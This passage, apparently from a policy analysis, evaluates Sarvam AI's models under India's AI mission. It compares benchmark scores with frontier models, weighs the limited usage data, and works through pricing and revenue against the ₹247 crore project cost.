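|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 81.7 | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) | 89% |
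| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 71.7 | 82.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87% |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 84% |
| Finding facts online (BrowseComp) | 49.5 | 91.2 (Kimi K3) | 54% |

The official's figure is about right for the first three tests, but dividing one score by the other makes the gap look small. On the science test, GPT-5.6 Sol gets about 6 per cent of questions wrong, while Sarvam-105B misses 21 per cent, more than three times as many. Sarvam-105B does much worse on BrowseComp, which requires a long series of steps. Kimi K3 leads that test. It is made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models.

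Agarwal and Jain also list scores of 64.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 11.2 for Sarvam-105B on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The comparison is probably unfair, since Claude could use tools and Sarvam-105B apparently couldn't.

No cybersecurity scores were found for Indian models, although cybersecurity is one of the best justifications for a frontier fund. In other areas, Indian models have probably fallen further behind since August, because OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.

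On 22 November Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, an update that raised its model's average on eight tests of conversational agents from 42.6 in February to 73.9, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. The model's score on a measure of Indian-language ability rose from 30.1 to 79.1. These are Sarvam's own tests, and Sarvam had said that the model that scored 30.1 was winning 90 per cent of comparisons.

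Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the upgraded model's average score nearly matches that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and beats that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). Sarvam places the update in the "Flash-Lite" class of small, cheap models, so it doesn't claim to have caught up with the frontier.

A project costing ₹247 crore gave India a team that can train a large model from scratch and improve it quickly, which offers some encouragement to supporters of a ₹20,000 crore fund. Sarvam now plans a model with over a trillion parameters, roughly ten times as many as its largest so far.

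But *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sarvam's access to subsidised GPUs ended in March 2026, so it made most of the later improvement without them. That supports giving good teams a moderate grant and letting private investors pay for the next stage. Gemma 4 26B's results also suggest that model size isn't Sarvam's main problem. Google may have used better data or spent much more on training, and a bigger GPU budget would fix only the second of these. No Indian team has ever had ₹20,000 crore, so the first phase can't show what one would do with it.

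### Who uses the models?

The public figures mix together several kinds of use, and few of them measure the mission's own models.

AIKosh, which offers Sarvam's models among others, had recorded 26,000 downloads by December 2025. That count includes datasets and predates the release of Sarvam's two large models. PIB reports 1.2 million downloads for Bhashini, but the mission didn't create that service.

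**Government use.** Some of the 20 challenge-funded tools in public bodies may run on Indian foundation models, but the total doesn't distinguish these from tools that use foreign models or simpler software. In defence, officials have so far asked organisations only to explore uses for the mission's models, not to pilot them.

**Company and public use.** Sarvam-30B runs Samvaad, Sarvam's service for building voice and chat agents, and Sarvam-105B runs its assistant, Indus. The company aims these products partly at banks and government departments that want to keep their data private. There are few usage figures, but Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* reports that Sarvam-Translate had handled over 100,000 translation requests. Kisan e-Mitra receives that many queries from farmers in a week.

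Bhashini has over 450 "active customers", but some may be public bodies that pay nothing. There appears to be no public count of Sarvam's paying customers. In April, Sarvam was still offering its large models free through its own service. In November, it hired the former head of Google Cloud in India as president. *Sarvam's next big bet* (Business Today, 2026) said the company's bigger test would be turning its research into a sustainable business.

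Sarvam's low prices could help it win customers. It charges ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*. A typical mix of the two costs ₹13.75 per million tokens, or about $0.15, compared with $0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A compressed version of the new model also fits on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital could run it on its own premises.

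These are introductory prices, however, and Sarvam guarantees them only until the end of 2026. They also bring in very little per answer. At ₹13.75 per million tokens, Sarvam would have to sell about 179 trillion tokens to take in the ₹247 crore that its first-phase project cost, before paying for computing. If each answer used 1,000 tokens, seven million farmers asking one question a day would take 70 years to use that many.

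Sarvam has also begun to earn money from other developers' models. On 16 November it launched Token Factory, which rents out eight models, six of them Chinese, on GPUs in India that Sarvam obtained without government support. Critics said that a company chosen to build Indian models shouldn't sell foreign ones. Pratyush Kumar replied that many Indian companies need their data to stay in the country, whichever model they use.
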